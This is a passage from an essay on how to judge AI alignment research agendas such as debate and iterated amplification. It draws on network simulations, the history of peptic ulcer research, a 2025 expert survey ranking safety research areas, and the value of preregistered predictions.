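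Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion with computer simulations. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains them with an example about doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients and a new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and chooses again.

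If the new drug happens to do badly in early trials and every doctor hears about it, they may all switch to the old drug. They then collect no more data on the new one and never discover their mistake. When each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the group takes longer to agree but more often settles on the better drug, because a few doctors keep using the new drug long enough for later results to correct the early ones. Stubborn doctors can have the same effect. But in Zollman's simulations, groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree.

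Amplification may have been like the abandoned drug, since hardly anyone tested it after 2021, so no new results could change people's minds. Debate kept enough researchers after its disappointing result in 2022 for testing to continue.

Zollman's result about communication is fragile, however. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other numbers and found that limiting contact helps only when learning is especially hard, with few researchers, little data and a tiny difference between the options. In a group of six, if the new drug works for 51% of patients instead of 50.1%, the advantage of limited contact shrinks to about 2%, and at 53% it disappears. They conclude that limiting communication is poor advice for real scientists, who usually can't tell which situation they are in. Across models, groups still benefited from diversity that lasted for a while and then gave way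 to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many things known to help groups, from habit to imperfect communication, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

Zollman's historical example has not held up well either. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium is the major cause. In the usual account, research on bacteria stopped because of a large 1954 study by the American gastroenterologist Palmer, who found none in the stomachs of 1,180 people because he used an unsuitable method. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already largely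 abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

Their explanation is more relevant to alignment than the original story. Earlier supporters of the bacterial hypothesis had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't repeat their findings. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid seemed to work, including surgery to cut the nerve that controls its secretion. One small study did find spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but hardly anyone followed it up. So a correct idea almost disappeared because its first versions failed and the rival approach was useful to doctors, whether or not it was right about the cause.

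These models and the ulcer case suggest that a field benefits when some researchers persist with unpopular ideas, because the ideas get tested. But if those researchers persist out of ambition or stubbornness, an agenda's survival is only weak evidence that it is right. Irving's loyalty to debate may have been very good for alignment research even if debate turns out not to work.

### Expert ratings

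Funders who can't judge agendas by their survival could ask experts instead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy surveyed experts between December 2024 and March 2025. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) report answers from 53 of the 515 researchers they invited. They ran the survey partly because funders might otherwise follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches, which is close to treating survival as a measure of quality.

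Respondents rated research areas from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's central problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area's promise and ranked the 76 areas with enough answers.

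| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 47 |
| Recursive reward modeling | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 | 63 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 69 |

Debate ranked first among the three proposals from 2018, which fits its survival. But respondents considered amplification almost as important, four years after it had lost its programme at OpenAI. Feedback from AI models, which companies use, ranked last of the five. Respondents may have thought that another $10 million would make little difference to something companies already pay for, but that wouldn't explain its low rating for importance. The list did not include plain RLHF.

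The differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. Only eight to ten people rated each area, and if one person had given debate one point less for importance, it would have tied with amplification. The survey also described recursive reward modeling as breaking complex tasks into simpler subtasks with clearer rewards, which is not quite what Leike and colleagues proposed and sounds a lot like the survey's description of amplification. Amplification still scored 0.78 points higher for importance, which suggests that people were rating the names or that the numbers are noisy.

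The respondents also weren't independent of the agendas. O'Brien and colleagues started by inviting the first authors and some co-authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Irving co-wrote both of their examples for debate, the 2018 proposal and the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether experts favoured their own fields. They warn readers to treat the results as only a rough guide.

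The ratings also concern what Laudan calls pursuit, since the tractability question was about what a particular sum could achieve in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this puts long-term research at a disadvantage. They list amplification and eliciting latent knowledge among the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability, which may deserve more money for longer. A better survey would have separate questions on whether a method is likely to work and whether it is worth studying, and would compare the answers of people who work on each agenda with those of people who don't.

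### Evidence that an unsound agenda would find hard to produce

The illustrative rates favour testing an agenda by whether it continues after its proponent leaves, provided that the departure had nothing to do with the agenda's merits and that the remaining researchers were free to drop it. Irving thinks researchers overestimate how much an agenda depends on them, because their company would take over some of the work if they left. He made this point to 80,000 Hours while arguing that many safety researchers at AI companies should join governments.

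Irving argues mainly from diminishing returns. AI companies already have many safety researchers, so one more contributes less there than at a government institute or a non-profit, though he says it would probably be bad if they all left at once. This is career advice from someone who had just spent two years in government, and he offers no data on what happens to agendas after people leave. A company can also replace a researcher's contribution to safety without continuing the same agenda, as OpenAI did when it lost Christiano and later chose recursive reward modeling. Irving may therefore be right that researchers would contribute more elsewhere, but too optimistic that their agendas would continue without them.

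If he is right about agendas too, an agenda's survival after a researcher leaves tells us less about its quality. A company that fills every gap because it has the staff and budget will continue unsound agendas along with sound ones. Survival is the strongest evidence of quality when the remaining researchers could easily have worked on something else and chose not to.

Adoption by outside researchers avoids some of these difficulties, because they have no loyalty to the proponent and their funding usually doesn't depend on the agenda. But they tend to pick ideas that are easy to find and test, so they may overlook a good agenda. Adoption is therefore stronger evidence for an agenda than lack of adoption is against it.

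Answers to known objections are more direct evidence, since they concern the method and not the people working on it. But counting unanswered objections can mislead, because an agenda with none may have had no serious critics, and debate has a long list of known faults partly because Barnes spent months looking for them. A better test is whether an answer covers the cases that prompted the objection. According to Barnes, prover-estimator debate does not, so it should raise confidence in debate only modestly.

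The most convincing evidence would be predictions that researchers publish before they run an experiment. For example, they could test Elasky and colleagues' rule that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing right answers and the judge checks the critic's objections. They could take ten new pairs of models, measure each critic and judge separately, and publish predictions about which pairs will benefit from debate. Suppose a sound rule would predict about 80% of pairs correctly and guessing would predict about half. Eight correct predictions out of ten would then have a likelihood ratio of about 7, enough to raise a 20% probability that the rule is sound to 63%.

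That would be a larger update than any in the table, and a small team could run the experiment in a few months. The result would support the rule but not the whole agenda, because the experiment would have to use questions whose answers the researchers already know. But a proponent couldn't produce it by persisting, and any other group could repeat the experiment with ten more pairs.
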